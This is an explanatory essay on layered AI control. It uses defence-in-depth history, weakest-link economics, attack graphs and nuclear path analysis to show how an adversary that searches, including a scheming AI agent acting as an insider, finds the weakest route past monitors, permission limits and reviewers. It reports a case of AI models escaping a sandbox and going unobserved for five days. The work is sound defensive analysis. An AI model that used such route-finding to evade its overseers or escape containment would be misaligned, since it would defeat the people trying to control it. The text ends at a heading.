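# Weakest links and redundancy in layered AI control against an adversary that searches

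## Layered control of AI systems and the adversary that searches

AI control is the branch of AI safety that tries to keep harm small even if an AI system is trying to cause it. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023. Control applies especially to AI agents, which act on their own (writing and running code, changing files, sending messages) instead of only answering questions. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the aim as getting useful work out of such agents even when they misbehave on purpose. The field is small but no longer purely academic. Its second annual conference drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in April 2026, and the conference summary, *ControlConf 2026* (2026), says the leading AI companies are now putting control into practice.

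Alignment aims to build systems that do not try to do harm. Control addresses the possibility that alignment has failed without anyone noticing. CSET gives two main ways this could happen. Training meant to remove a dangerous tendency can teach a model to hide it, and someone who tampers with the training data can plant behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Tests before release may miss both problems. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* therefore treats alignment and control as two lines of defence. A model that schemes, meaning one that hides its aims and works against safety measures, causes a catastrophe only if both have failed.

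Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as under control if it cannot do damage, however badly misaligned it is. The designer therefore does not need to determine the model's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably, but safety depends entirely on whether the model can get past the obstacles in its way.

Each protective measure that can stop a harmful action is a layer. Permission limits are the most familiar kind. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions the job needs. An agent under that rule might be able to propose changes to a company's code but not apply them without a person's approval. Other limits cap how much data can leave a data centre or how long a program can run. Automatic monitors, often AI models themselves, read an agent's actions or its written reasoning and flag what looks suspicious. Human reviewers examine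 the flagged cases, or sign off on the most sensitive actions even if no monitor has flagged them. Companies also log what their agents do. A log can help stop an action only if somebody reads it in time, so it is not strictly a layer, but it matters a great deal for what happens after a failed attempt.

These controls take staff time and computing power. A company may run thousands of agents without pause, and as CSET points out, its staff cannot read every proposed code change, approve every experiment and study every log. Monitors that run on large models use computing power that the company would rather spend on research. The usual answer is to combine several imperfect layers that each need few resources, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses.

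### From trenches to Swiss cheese

That hope is called defence in depth. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the idea to the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced reliance on a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. An enemy who broke through the first line would run into the next. The engineers who built plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, in the Second World War borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last emergency shutdown device that would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators.

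In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told the public that even the destruction of a reactor core would do no harm "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached", a passage that NRC (2016) treats as central to the concept of defense in depth. The phrase itself seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the term had not always been used or defined consistently.

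When defence in depth moved from warfare to reactor safety, it no longer assumed an enemy probing for gaps. Its best-known picture comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) explains that the holes open and close at random, and that harm occurs when they all line up by chance. The model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action.

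The picture is popular, but people read it in different ways. Perneger surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew the model well and asked how one would use it to make a system safer. About 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although the model supports both answers equally well. The respondents had volunteered, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that even people who like the picture mostly do not conclude from it that they should add layers, as people in AI safety usually do.

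The case for adding layers is arithmetical. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion times, which is a hundred million times less often than the single technique fails. The calculation depends on independence, since ten layers with exactly the same weakness fail together 1 time in 10. Less obviously, it also assumes that hazards arise without regard to where the layers are weak. That is often a fair assumption for accidents. For example, a nurse who picks up the wrong vial does not time the mistake for when the pharmacist is tired.

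### What changes when the hazard looks for the hole

A searcher is an adversary that compares routes, varies its attempts and learns from failures. A route here is a sequence of steps leading to harm, together with the control layers along it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) explain why methods built for accidents go wrong against such an adversary. Analysts at the time commonly estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. The probability of an earthquake does not depend on the defences against it, but an attacker picks the target after looking at the defences, so the first two factors depend on what the attacker knows, which the defender may not know.

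In the main example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans: A, with a 30% chance of success, or B, with 60%. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack from 1 million to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict plan B and spend the whole budget guarding against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 576,000. The search also raises the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72% (60% through B, plus 30% of the remaining 40% through A), although neither plan has become any easier.

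In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reached a similar result for defending many sites on a limited budget. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money where it has the greatest effect. A strategic adversary, however, will attack the most vulnerable site, which security economists call the weakest link, so the best policy is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage there.

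A searching adversary can also choose when to attack. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. The higher the threshold, the longer the attacker waits and the more likely each attack is to succeed. A layer that works on 364 days of the year gives little protection against an attacker who can tell which day it will fail, and a defender who measures average performance will miss this weakness.

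The searcher can also persist. A failed attempt uses some of the searcher's resources, but it also reveals something about what the layer stops, which can inform the next attempt. AI agents can keep this up for longer than people can. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and entered the production databases of the AI platform Hugging Face, where they went unobserved for five days, according to ABI Research. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* reports that they took about 17,000 actions, most of which were unsuccessful.

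The number of layers is a poor guide to safety against an adversary that searches for weaknesses. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that an intelligent adversary can target the weakest point of each layer, and that a sufficiently capable one may pass any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. Chris Leong commented on the essay that six children standing in a line in front of a tank are not defence in depth. A figure like ten billion to one therefore holds for accidents, but needs a separate argument for an adversary that searches. OscarD allows, however, that a layer unlikely to stop an attack may still delay it, make it harder or raise the alarm.

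### Outsiders and insiders

The adversary that searches the layers around an AI system can be either an outside attacker who wants to misuse the model for something its developer forbids, or the model itself. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* classes both scheming models and human spies as insider threats, meaning authorised users who misuse their privileges, unlike hackers, who have no authorisation.

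Security work has long treated insiders and outsiders differently. Buck Shlegeris, in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, places them at two ends of a spectrum. Against outsiders, organisations try to rely on fixed, fully automated restrictions on what anyone can do. Such restrictions are not enough against insiders, who need real access to do their jobs. The methods do overlap: staff investigate odd events hoping to catch hackers, and companies give employees tools that permit only known, safe operations. But being good at defending against one kind of threat does not guarantee being good at defending against the other. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the experience of personnel security to AI, describes conventional cyber security as necessary against external attacks but unable to solve the problem of AI insiders.

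The two adversaries differ in how many tries they get. An outsider can keep trying until time or money runs out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models this for someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It uses one curve to relate the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests that get an answer, and a separate distribution to describe how much time such attackers are willing to spend. A model working inside a company could try during any task, and thousands of copies may be running at once, so it has far more chances than any outsider, whether or not it can safely use them.

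Their knowledge of the defence also differs. The outsider learns about the layers mostly by encountering them. An agent that works on a company's own software may be able to read how its monitors operate, unless its operators withhold that information. An agent that sees little of its surroundings may not know whether anyone is watching.

The largest difference is probably in the consequences of being caught. A banned outsider can often come back under another name, which is harder for a model because its copies share the same trained parameters. If investigators trace one attempt to the model, that is evidence against every copy, and the developer can restrict, retrain or withdraw the model. Brown and Cox observe that deterrence plays no role in the safety analysis of machines but is important in security, and it could matter most for insiders. An insider with much to lose has reason to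 behave like the patient attacker and wait for good odds. All of this assumes that the company notices the attempt and acts on it, which is far from certain.

Most published measurements of AI safeguards concern outsiders. Human or automated testers pose as users and count how often they get a forbidden answer or action. Control evaluations test the insider case, but they need someone to play the hostile model, and CSET notes that current ones rely on red teams (testers who act as the adversary) of human-level ability. It is hard to say whether an outsider's success rate overstates or understates an insider's, because outsiders in tests usually get many tries without penalty but may know less about the defence than a model inside the company.

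### A running example

In this hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to write software and wants to stop it from sending confidential files outside the company. The main route is the company's normal release process, which has three layers of control: a permission limit, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer. Each layer misses 10% of harmful attempts. (Even a permission limit can miss some, for instance because someone granted an exception and forgot to withdraw it.) The side route is an old file-sharing tool that the agent can still reach. Its only layer is an automatic filter that misses 2% of harmful attempts.

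| Route | Layers | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Permission limit, automatic monitor, human reviewer | 10% | 0.1%, if the layers fail independently |
| Side | Automatic filter | 2% | 2% |

The miss rate is the probability that a layer fails to stop a harmful attempt. It depends on both the layer and the kind of attempt, so a monitor that misses 10% of clumsy attempts may miss a much larger share of careful ones. The joint miss rate is the probability that every layer on a route fails on the same attempt. On the main route, where each of three layers misses 10%, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, provided that getting past one layer doesn't make an attempt more likely to get past the next. On the side route, which has only the filter, it is 2%, or 1 in 50. An attempt is therefore twenty times as likely to get through on the side route, even though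 the filter's miss rate is one-fifth that of any layer on the main route.

The risk from the side route depends on who is making the attempts. Suppose 1,000 harmful actions happen by accident in a company where 99% of the agent's work goes through the main route. About 990 of them meet all three layers, and about one gets through. The other ten take the side route, where they meet only the filter, and the expected number that get through is 0.2. The total is about 1.2. If an adversary has found the side route and sends all 1,000 actions that way, about 20 get through.

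A false alarm is a harmless action that a layer blocks or flags. If the agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day on the main route and the monitor flags 1% of them, the reviewer has 100 false alarms to read each day. Improving one layer can weaken the next. If the company makes the monitor stricter, the monitor's miss rate falls, but the false alarms might rise to 500. A reviewer with five times as much to read will read less carefully, so the reviewer's miss rate may rise above 10%.

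The detection rate is the probability that somebody notices a failed attempt and traces it to the adversary. A filter can stop an attempt without anyone detecting it. Of 100 attempts on the side route, the filter stops about 98. If staff trace 49 of those to the agent, the detection rate is 50%, and the agent is unlikely to get close to 100 attempts. If the filter only returns an error message that nobody reads, the detection rate is zero, and the agent can keep trying until one attempt gets through.

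## Deciding whether the weakest part, the strongest part or the sum sets the protection

In the running example, the joint miss rate is 2% on the side route and 0.1% on the main route, if the main route's layers fail independently. The right way to combine these figures into a measure of the whole company's safety depends on how the parts are arranged.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three such rules in 1983 for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay. Under total effort, the community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Under weakest link, it gets only the smallest contribution, as on an island where each landowner maintains one stretch of the dyke. Under best shot, only the largest contribution counts. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), compares all three to city walls: a wall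 whose strength depends on the combined work of its builders, a wall of uneven height that is only as good as its lowest point, and a set of walls of which only the highest matters.

Many real systems fall in between. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original paper, describes some of these mixtures by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. The result is total effort if every weight is 1, and weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have zero.

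### Varian's model

Varian applied the three rules to computer systems that several people maintain. Person i puts in effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F(x)), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. P rises with F, but each further unit of F adds less than the one before. Each person chooses an effort to maximise

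vᵢP(F(x)) − cᵢxᵢ

while a planner who cared about two defenders equally would maximise

(v₁ + v₂)P(F(x)) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂.

Under total effort, person 1 adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, at v₁P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁, where P′ is the gain in probability from one more unit. This condition determines the total effort person 1 wants, whoever supplies it. If person 2 has more to gain per unit of cost, person 2 wants a higher total, and once person 2 has supplied it, person 1 has no reason to add anything. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own effort alone, the person with the highest ratio of value to cost supplies all the effort and everybody else free rides.

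The planner counts both people's gains and assigns all the work to the person with the lower cost, c, so the planner's condition is (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁ + x₂) = c. Separate defenders therefore always do too little, and sometimes the wrong person does the work, because the person who cares most about the system is not always the one who can protect it at the lowest cost.

Under weakest link, any effort beyond the other person's is wasted. Each person therefore matches the other's effort up to a personal limit, which is the effort they would choose if protection depended on them alone. The two are in equilibrium whenever they put in equal effort, at any level from zero to the lower of their limits. Both prefer the top of that range, but neither can raise the protection alone. The planner's condition becomes (v₁ + v₂)P′(x) = c₁ + c₂, because raising the minimum by one unit requires another unit of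 effort from each person.

Best shot works out much like total effort, with one person contributing and the rest free riding.

For example, let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that the system fails with probability e^(−x), and suppose each of two defenders values a working system at 10 and effort costs 1 per unit. Under total effort, the planner's condition is 20e^(−x) = 1, so the system fails 5% of the time and the defenders put in about 3.0 units of effort in all. Under weakest link, the condition is 20e^(−x) = 2. Each defender puts in about 2.3 units, which raises the total by about half to 4.6, yet the system fails 10% of the time, twice as often as under total effort.

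| Rule | Combined effort at the optimum | Failures at the optimum | Failures when each defender decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.0 | 5% | 10% |
| Best shot | 3.0 | 5% | 10% |
| Weakest link | 4.6 | 10% | 10% at best, 100% at worst |

Weakest link can turn out better than the last column suggests, because two selfish defenders can do as well as the planner if they settle at the top of the range, which is not possible under total effort. Varian shows that taking turns helps, because if one defender moves first and the other can see the result, the first chooses the highest level that the other will match. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reports that laboratory players who moved one after another behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, while players who chose at the same time came only part of the way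 to the predicted behaviour.

### When more defenders help and when they hurt

Suppose the two defenders still value the system at 10 each, but effort costs one of them 1 per unit and the other 2. Under total effort, the defender with the lower cost does all the work, and the system fails 10% of the time. Under weakest link, the defender with the higher cost stops adding effort first, when 10e^(−x) = 2, so the system fails 20% of the time even if both coordinate as well as they can.

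If a third defender with a unit cost of 4 joins, the failure rate stays the same under total effort but rises to 40% under weakest link. If the third defender's unit cost is 0.5 instead, the failure rate falls to 5% under total effort and stays at 20% under weakest link. A larger group is likely to have both a lower minimum unit cost and a higher maximum. Varian concludes that adding defenders makes systems more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

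This depends on the defenders having different costs. If they are all alike, the number of defenders does not affect equilibrium reliability under either rule. Under total effort, the planner would want more protection as the group grows, because more people benefit from it, so the shortfall widens.

### Defences with several owners

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), took the three rules to networks of any size. They also let each player buy "self-insurance", such as backups, which makes an attack less damaging but no less likely to succeed. A player who starts with wealth M, faces an attack with probability p and stands to lose L ends up on average with

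M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

where e is the player's protection effort, s the amount of self-insurance, b and c their unit costs, and H the protection that the whole network achieves under whichever rule applies.

Under total effort, a player in a network of N receives only 1/N of the benefit of their own effort. Self-insurance aside, the player therefore protects only if the expected loss pL is more than N times the cost of protection b, whereas a planner would have everyone protect as soon as pL exceeded b.

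When protection depends on the weakest link, large groups are fragile. If each player has a 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one will is about 10% with 10 players and 63% with 100. Anyone who expects a dropout does better to stop protecting and buy backups, so the slightest rumour of a defection is enough for cooperation to collapse, according to Grossklags and colleagues.

Under best shot, the planner would have one player protect fully and the rest do nothing. Grossklags and colleagues find that players left to themselves go back and forth, all starting to protect when nobody is protecting and all stopping once somebody is. It would be stable for one particular player to protect while the others never do, provided that protection costs that player less than both the expected loss and insurance, but the players have no way to agree on who it should be.

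They add a game called weakest target, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected player. They suggest it as a model of insider attacks, since a disgruntled employee can easily work out where to do the most damage for the least effort. The players usually spend too much. Each wants to be slightly better protected than the worst, so no fixed set of efforts is stable. If the attacker is certain to succeed against the least protected player, a planner would leave one player unprotected as a decoy and have the others make barely more than zero effort.

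Weakest-target and weakest-link problems differ in who bears the loss. When a burglar breaks into one house, the neighbours lose nothing, but a laboratory bears the loss whichever of its systems an attacker breaches. It therefore gains nothing by diverting an attack from one of its systems to another, unless the second holds nothing of value, as with a deliberate decoy.

When there are several defenders, they can also spend on the wrong things. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models cybersecurity in the age of AI, suggests that defenders invest too much in private defence and too little in shared infrastructure for collecting signals of attack.

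Varian considers how the law might correct such incentives. Under total effort, the defender whose effort costs least should pay a fine equal to the losses that a failure causes everyone else. Under weakest link, making one party pay for every failure does not work in general, because everyone's effort is necessary. Courts instead need to set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

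*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tested a minimum standard in a simulated economy of 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. Many of the inputs came from real data. At the start, the average company has a 28% chance of stopping an attack, and must spend about 1% of its wealth each round to keep it there. The gangs are about a thousandth as rich as the companies. They pay for each attempt, and attack only if they expect a profit and can afford it. In every round, each company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimises its own expected loss.

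With no minimum on security spending, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. Most found it cheapest to do nothing in the early rounds, when the gangs collected most of their ransoms, and security spending rose too late to save them. A compulsory minimum of 1% did not save them either, although most of their wealth then went on security instead of ransoms. The gangs survived on small, poorly protected companies, and after about 700 rounds even the well-protected companies had run out of money.

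With a minimum of 2%, the attacks stopped. The average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% by about round 10, compared with about round 600 at 1%. By round 10, the gangs had not yet made enough money to attack companies that were both rich and well protected. The companies spent less on security in total than at 1%. Higher minimums also ended the attacks but wasted money. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

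The weakest-link effect in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation emerged because attackers used wealth taken from weak companies to attack strong ones. This result is more interesting because the researchers did not program it in, but the 2% figure should not be generalized far. In the main runs, wealth can move or disappear but never grow. When companies could grow by 1% or more per round, their growth exceeded their losses even with no security. A breach at one company also cannot spread directly to another. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that, where attackers reinvest what they take, a security minimum that applies early enough protects even companies that would have protected themselves anyway.

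### Defences with one owner

A laboratory that owns every layer is like Varian's planner. It has no other party to free ride on or sue, and it can require every part to meet a minimum. The planner's conditions still apply, so under total effort the work should go where it costs least, and under weakest link all the parts should be raised together.

Adding parts has a different effect when the system has a single owner, though. In Varian's model, each new defender also adds a new stake in the system. When a laboratory opens another route for moving files, it has one more thing to protect, but a leak is no worse than before. Suppose that keeping the files safe is worth 20 to the laboratory and that protecting each of n routes costs 1 per unit of effort. Under weakest link, the best level of effort on each route, x, satisfies 20e^(−x) = n. The system then fails 5% of the time with one route,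 10% with two and 20% with four. More parts are therefore bad for a single owner under weakest link, whether or not their costs differ.

A laboratory may also fail to act as a single owner. One team might run the permission system, another train the monitor and a third manage the reviewers, each within its own budget. If each team counts on the others to catch what it misses, the results about free riding apply inside the laboratory.

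### Adding an attacker who responds

Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how hard to try, rather than the mostly fixed hazard discussed so far. The defender puts in effort x, the attacker puts in effort y, and the system works with probability P(x − y). The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of unit cost to potential gain. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it that way. If the attacker does, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker tries hard enough to keep the defender at that level. This result doesn't require a second owner, so it also applies to a single laboratory.

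The attacker's best level of effort depends on the shape of P. If each further unit of net protection adds less to P than the last, as in the rest of Varian's paper, then each further unit of attack does more damage than the one before. The attacker then does best by making either no effort or the greatest possible effort, so a defence just strong enough to make a small attack unprofitable may not deter a large one.

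*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) avoids this problem by making the outcome depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. In the simplest version, a part survives with probability t/(t + T), where t is the defender's effort on it and T the attacker's. Hausken then compares series systems, which fail if any part fails, with parallel systems, which fail only if every part does.

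In a series system of two parts that both sides value equally, a defender whose costs equal the attacker's gains nothing, because its spending uses up the entire expected benefit. If the attacker's costs are twice the defender's, each part survives two times in three, but both survive only 44% of the time, and the attacker still has the advantage. In a parallel system the advantage shifts to the defender. Even with twice the attacker's costs, it keeps at least one part 56% of the time, although it keeps each part only one time in three. Hausken attributes this to substitution. In a series system the attacker can move effort to whichever part is cheapest to attack, while the defender has to cover them all.

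*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) starts from an established result for a defender who must match or beat an attacker on every one of n parts. The defender has an average budget of X, the attacker has an average budget of Y, and both can randomize their allocations. With α = nY/X, the defender succeeds with probability 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger. Each additional part has the same effect as giving the attacker another budget of Y. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget succeeds 95% of the time with one part, 90% with two and 50% with ten. Ten parts therefore cancel out the tenfold advantage, because a defender with the same budget as the attacker and only one part to protect also succeeds 50% of the time.

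*Blue versus Red* (Fultz and Grossklags, 2009) models an attacker who pays a fine if caught. With a single target, the attacker stays away whenever the expected fine is larger than the most the attack could bring in, however weak the defence. With many targets whose defences hold or fail together, the attacker hits either all of them or none. The takings grow in proportion to the number of targets, but the attacker pays the fine only once. If each attack carries a 10% risk of being caught, attacking ten targets brings in ten times as much as attacking one but raises the chance of paying the fine only 6.5 times, to 65%.

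Cheap attacks can also change what a defender should spend money on. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can invest only in finding weaknesses with one who can also pay for a faster response to break-ins. When attacks cost very little, the second defender does best to spend all additional money on response. This cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and total costs from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. At the point where the attacker gives up, deterrence costs the second defender 2.58 and the first 3.40.

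### From efforts to layers and routes

The three rules are easier to apply to an AI system if we measure each layer's strength as s = −ln(miss rate). A layer that misses 10% of harmful attempts has a strength of 2.3, one that misses 2% has 3.9, and one that misses 0.1% has 6.9. The worked example above used the same scale, with a system of effort x failing with probability e^(−x). Multiplying miss rates is equivalent to adding strengths.

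| Arrangement | Rule | Combined strength | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers on one route | Total effort | Sum | 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.3 = 6.9, so 0.1% get through the main route |
| Layers on one route whose misses are nested | Best shot | Maximum | 2.3, so 10% get through the main route |
| Alternative routes | Weakest link | Minimum | The lower of 6.9 and 3.9, so 2% get through the side route |

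Misses are nested when everything that gets past the best layer would also get past the others, so the other layers add nothing. For example, if the monitor and the reviewer both rely on the agent's own description of its work, an attempt with a convincing description may pass both. Nesting is the worst case, because the joint miss rate can never be higher than that of the best layer on the route. Layers can also do better than they would if their misses were independent. If three layers each miss 10% of attempts but never the same ones, nothing gets past all three.

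Which route is weakest also depends on whether the misses are nested. In the running example, the side route, an old file-sharing tool with a single filter, is easier to get through than the main route if the main route's layers are independent. If the main route's misses are nested, 10% of attempts get through there, and the side route is safer. A designer who assumes independence could spend the whole budget on the wrong route.

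The weakest route sets the protection against an adversary who can compare the routes and choose freely. This doesn't hold for accidents, because they happen along the routes that normal traffic takes. An adversary who knows only some of the routes, or misjudges them, falls between these two cases.

Suppose the searcher knows both routes and the layers fail independently. A fourth layer on the main route that misses 10% of attempts would raise that route's strength from 6.9 to 9.2, but the company would be no better protected, because the minimum would still be 3.9. The same layer on the side route would raise that route's strength to 6.2 and cut the searcher's success rate from 2% to 0.2%. If the company could instead move its existing strength freely between the routes, it would do best to give each 5.4, and about 0.45% of attempts would get through on either. A layer that covers both routes,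 such as a check on everything leaving the company's network, adds its full strength to each and therefore to the minimum, as long as it fails independently of the rest.

Layers stand one behind another, but in Hausken's engineering terms they form a parallel system, because any one of them can stop an attack. The alternative routes form a series system, so a company with several layers on each of several routes has a series system of parallel subsystems. Hausken finds that unlimited parts in parallel give the defender the greatest possible benefit, however many such subsystems are in series. Enough layers on every route would therefore make up for any finite number of routes. But the parts in that model are independent, and nested layers would not help at all.

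Every route counts towards the minimum, including any that the designer has forgotten. The file-sharing tool in the running example is a typical forgotten route. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) note in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* that organisations often depend on old, weakly protected systems, some of little value, through which a skilled attacker can enter the rest of the network.

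## Listing the routes past the layers and finding the easiest one

The running example has only two routes, so a defender can see at a glance which is weakest. A real company may have thousands, and many of them share steps. Security engineers therefore draw the routes as a tree or a graph and use a computer to compare them.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree puts the harm at the top and breaks it into the steps that would cause it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. At each branching point, the adversary needs either any one of the branches (an OR) or all of them (an AND). In the running example, the harm is a confidential file leaving the company. The first branching point is an OR between the main route (the release process) and the side route (the old file-sharing tool). The main route is an AND because an attempt has to get past all three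 layers. The side route has a single step.

The defender assigns a miss rate to each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. At an AND, the miss rates multiply if the layers fail independently, which gives 0.1% for the main route. At an OR, a searcher picks the branch with the highest miss rate, so the top of the tree gets the side route's 2%. The same tree can instead record the effort each step takes the adversary, which is added up at an AND, while at an OR the searcher picks the branch that takes the least.

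Attack trees become clumsy when routes share steps, because each shared step has to be repeated on every branch that uses it. An attack graph avoids this repetition. Each point in the graph is a situation the adversary could be in, such as having a copy of the file, and each arrow is a step from one situation to another, labelled with the layers that guard it.

A graph also shows where an adversary could switch routes. Suppose route A has a layer that misses 50% of attempts followed by one that misses 1%, and route B has the same two layers in the opposite order. Each route lets through 0.5% of attempts. If the adversary can start on A and cross to B after one layer, it faces only the two layers that miss 50%, and 25% of attempts get through. A defender who assessed A and B separately would underestimate the adversary's success rate by a factor of 50.

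The number of routes grows quickly. Five stages with ten options each make 100,000 routes from only 50 options. The defender doesn't have to check them all, because finding the attacker's best route is a shortest-path problem, the kind navigation software solves. The length of each step is the strength of its layer, −ln(miss rate), so the shortest route is the one with the highest joint miss rate. Because no length is negative, standard algorithms can find the shortest route in a large graph within seconds.

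Adding up the lengths is right only if the layers fail independently. If their misses are nested, the sum overstates how safe a route is.

### The cheapest way to close every route

The shortest path is the attacker's best route, but the defender also needs to know where to block. A cut is a set of points that includes at least one on every route, so closing them all blocks every route. The minimum cut is the one that takes the least total effort to close. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1956 that this total equals the largest flow the network could carry if each point's capacity were the effort needed to close it. Computers can therefore find the minimum cut quickly too.

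Suppose the company would lose 1 day of work by removing the file-sharing tool, 30 days by shutting the agent out of the release process, and 10 days by withdrawing the agent's access to confidential files. Closing the two routes separately would lose 31 days. Withdrawing access to the files would close both and lose only 10 days, so it is the minimum cut. A defender who looked only at the ways out of the company would miss this option.

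Closing every route past the layers may not be worth the effort. Removing only the tool takes one day and sends the searcher back to the main route, where 0.1% of attempts get through, compared with 2% through the tool. Each repair can change which route is easiest, so the defender has to redo the calculation after each one. A fourth layer on the main route would not have helped while the tool was in place, but it would now cut the searcher's success rate from 0.1% to 0.01%.

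### Path analysis at nuclear sites

People who protect nuclear sites have used a version of this procedure for about fifty years. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) described how to use a programmable pocket calculator to estimate the chance that guards interrupt an intruder during a given sequence of actions. Later versions of the method cover whole sites. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (International Training Course, 2007) gives each path to the target a probability of interruption (the chance that guards arrive in time) and a probability of neutralisation (the chance that they then stop the intruder). The product of the two is the defence's effectiveness on that path, and the lowest such value is the effectiveness for the whole site.

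The analyst begins with a drawing. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, another chapter from the same course, divides the work into five steps:

1. Divide the site into areas, one inside another, from the public road to the target.
2. For each boundary between areas, list every element an intruder could go through, including doors, fences, ducts and the walls themselves.
3. Mark the targets.
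4. Merge elements that have identical protection, and drop boundaries that offer very little.
5. Give each remaining element a code, and connect it to the areas on either side.

The chapter's sample site has 13 elements, counting the vault that holds the target, and they form 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, which makes 72 × 72 = 5,184 combinations of routes in and out. Some elements skip a boundary, and the analyst draws these as "jumps". In one version of the sample site, the target enclosure shares a wall with the surrounding building, so an intruder who breaks through that wall never enters the guarded room in between. That wall adds 18 ways in. The file-sharing tool in the running example is also a jump, since it bypasses all three layers of the release process.

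The probability of interruption depends on when an alarm goes off as well as on whether it does. In this made-up path, guards need five minutes to arrive:

| Where the intruder might trip an alarm | Chance of detection | Time the intruder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 8 minutes |
| Outer door | 80% | 6 minutes |
| Inner wall | 90% | 3 minutes |
| Vault | 95% | 1 minute |

An alarm at the inner wall comes too late. The critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still helps, is the outer door. The intruder gets past the fence and the outer door unnoticed in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases, so the probability of interruption is 90%. The two best sensors on the path don't raise this probability because they come after the outer door. If the company fits a vault door that takes three minutes longer to open, an alarm at the inner wall leaves six minutes, and the probability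 of interruption rises to 99%. The new door doesn't detect intruders, and one with enough time will get through it, but the added delay gives guards time to respond to the inner wall alarm.

Timing matters even more with AI agents because they act quickly. If an agent can send a file in ten seconds and a reviewer takes half an hour to look at a flag, the flag cannot stop the transfer, however good the monitor is at recognising leaks. Holding outgoing files for an hour would give the reviewer time to stop the transfer, without any change to the monitor. The delay would slow legitimate work, but this is often less of a burden than a better monitor would be.

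Designers of nuclear sites aim for balanced protection, meaning that no path is much easier than the others. Software helps them look for imbalances like the one between the two routes in the running example. The course uses a program that calculates the probability of interruption for every path and lists the most vulnerable paths first. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a training tool that does much the same.

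The software comes with typical detection rates and delays for common sensors and barriers, but the International Training Course stresses that analysts must replace them with values from their own site. The equivalent mistake in AI control would be to use a monitor's miss rate from its developer's tests to analyze a different company's agents and tasks.

The other warning is that an insider, such as an employee, may have enough knowledge, access and authority to bypass some of the defences. In 2007 the course analysed such cases by hand, with worksheets, because its computer models dealt with outsiders. An AI agent inside a company likewise starts at a point on the graph that is already past several boundaries, and the exact point depends on its permissions for the current task.

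### Whether adversaries find the weakest route

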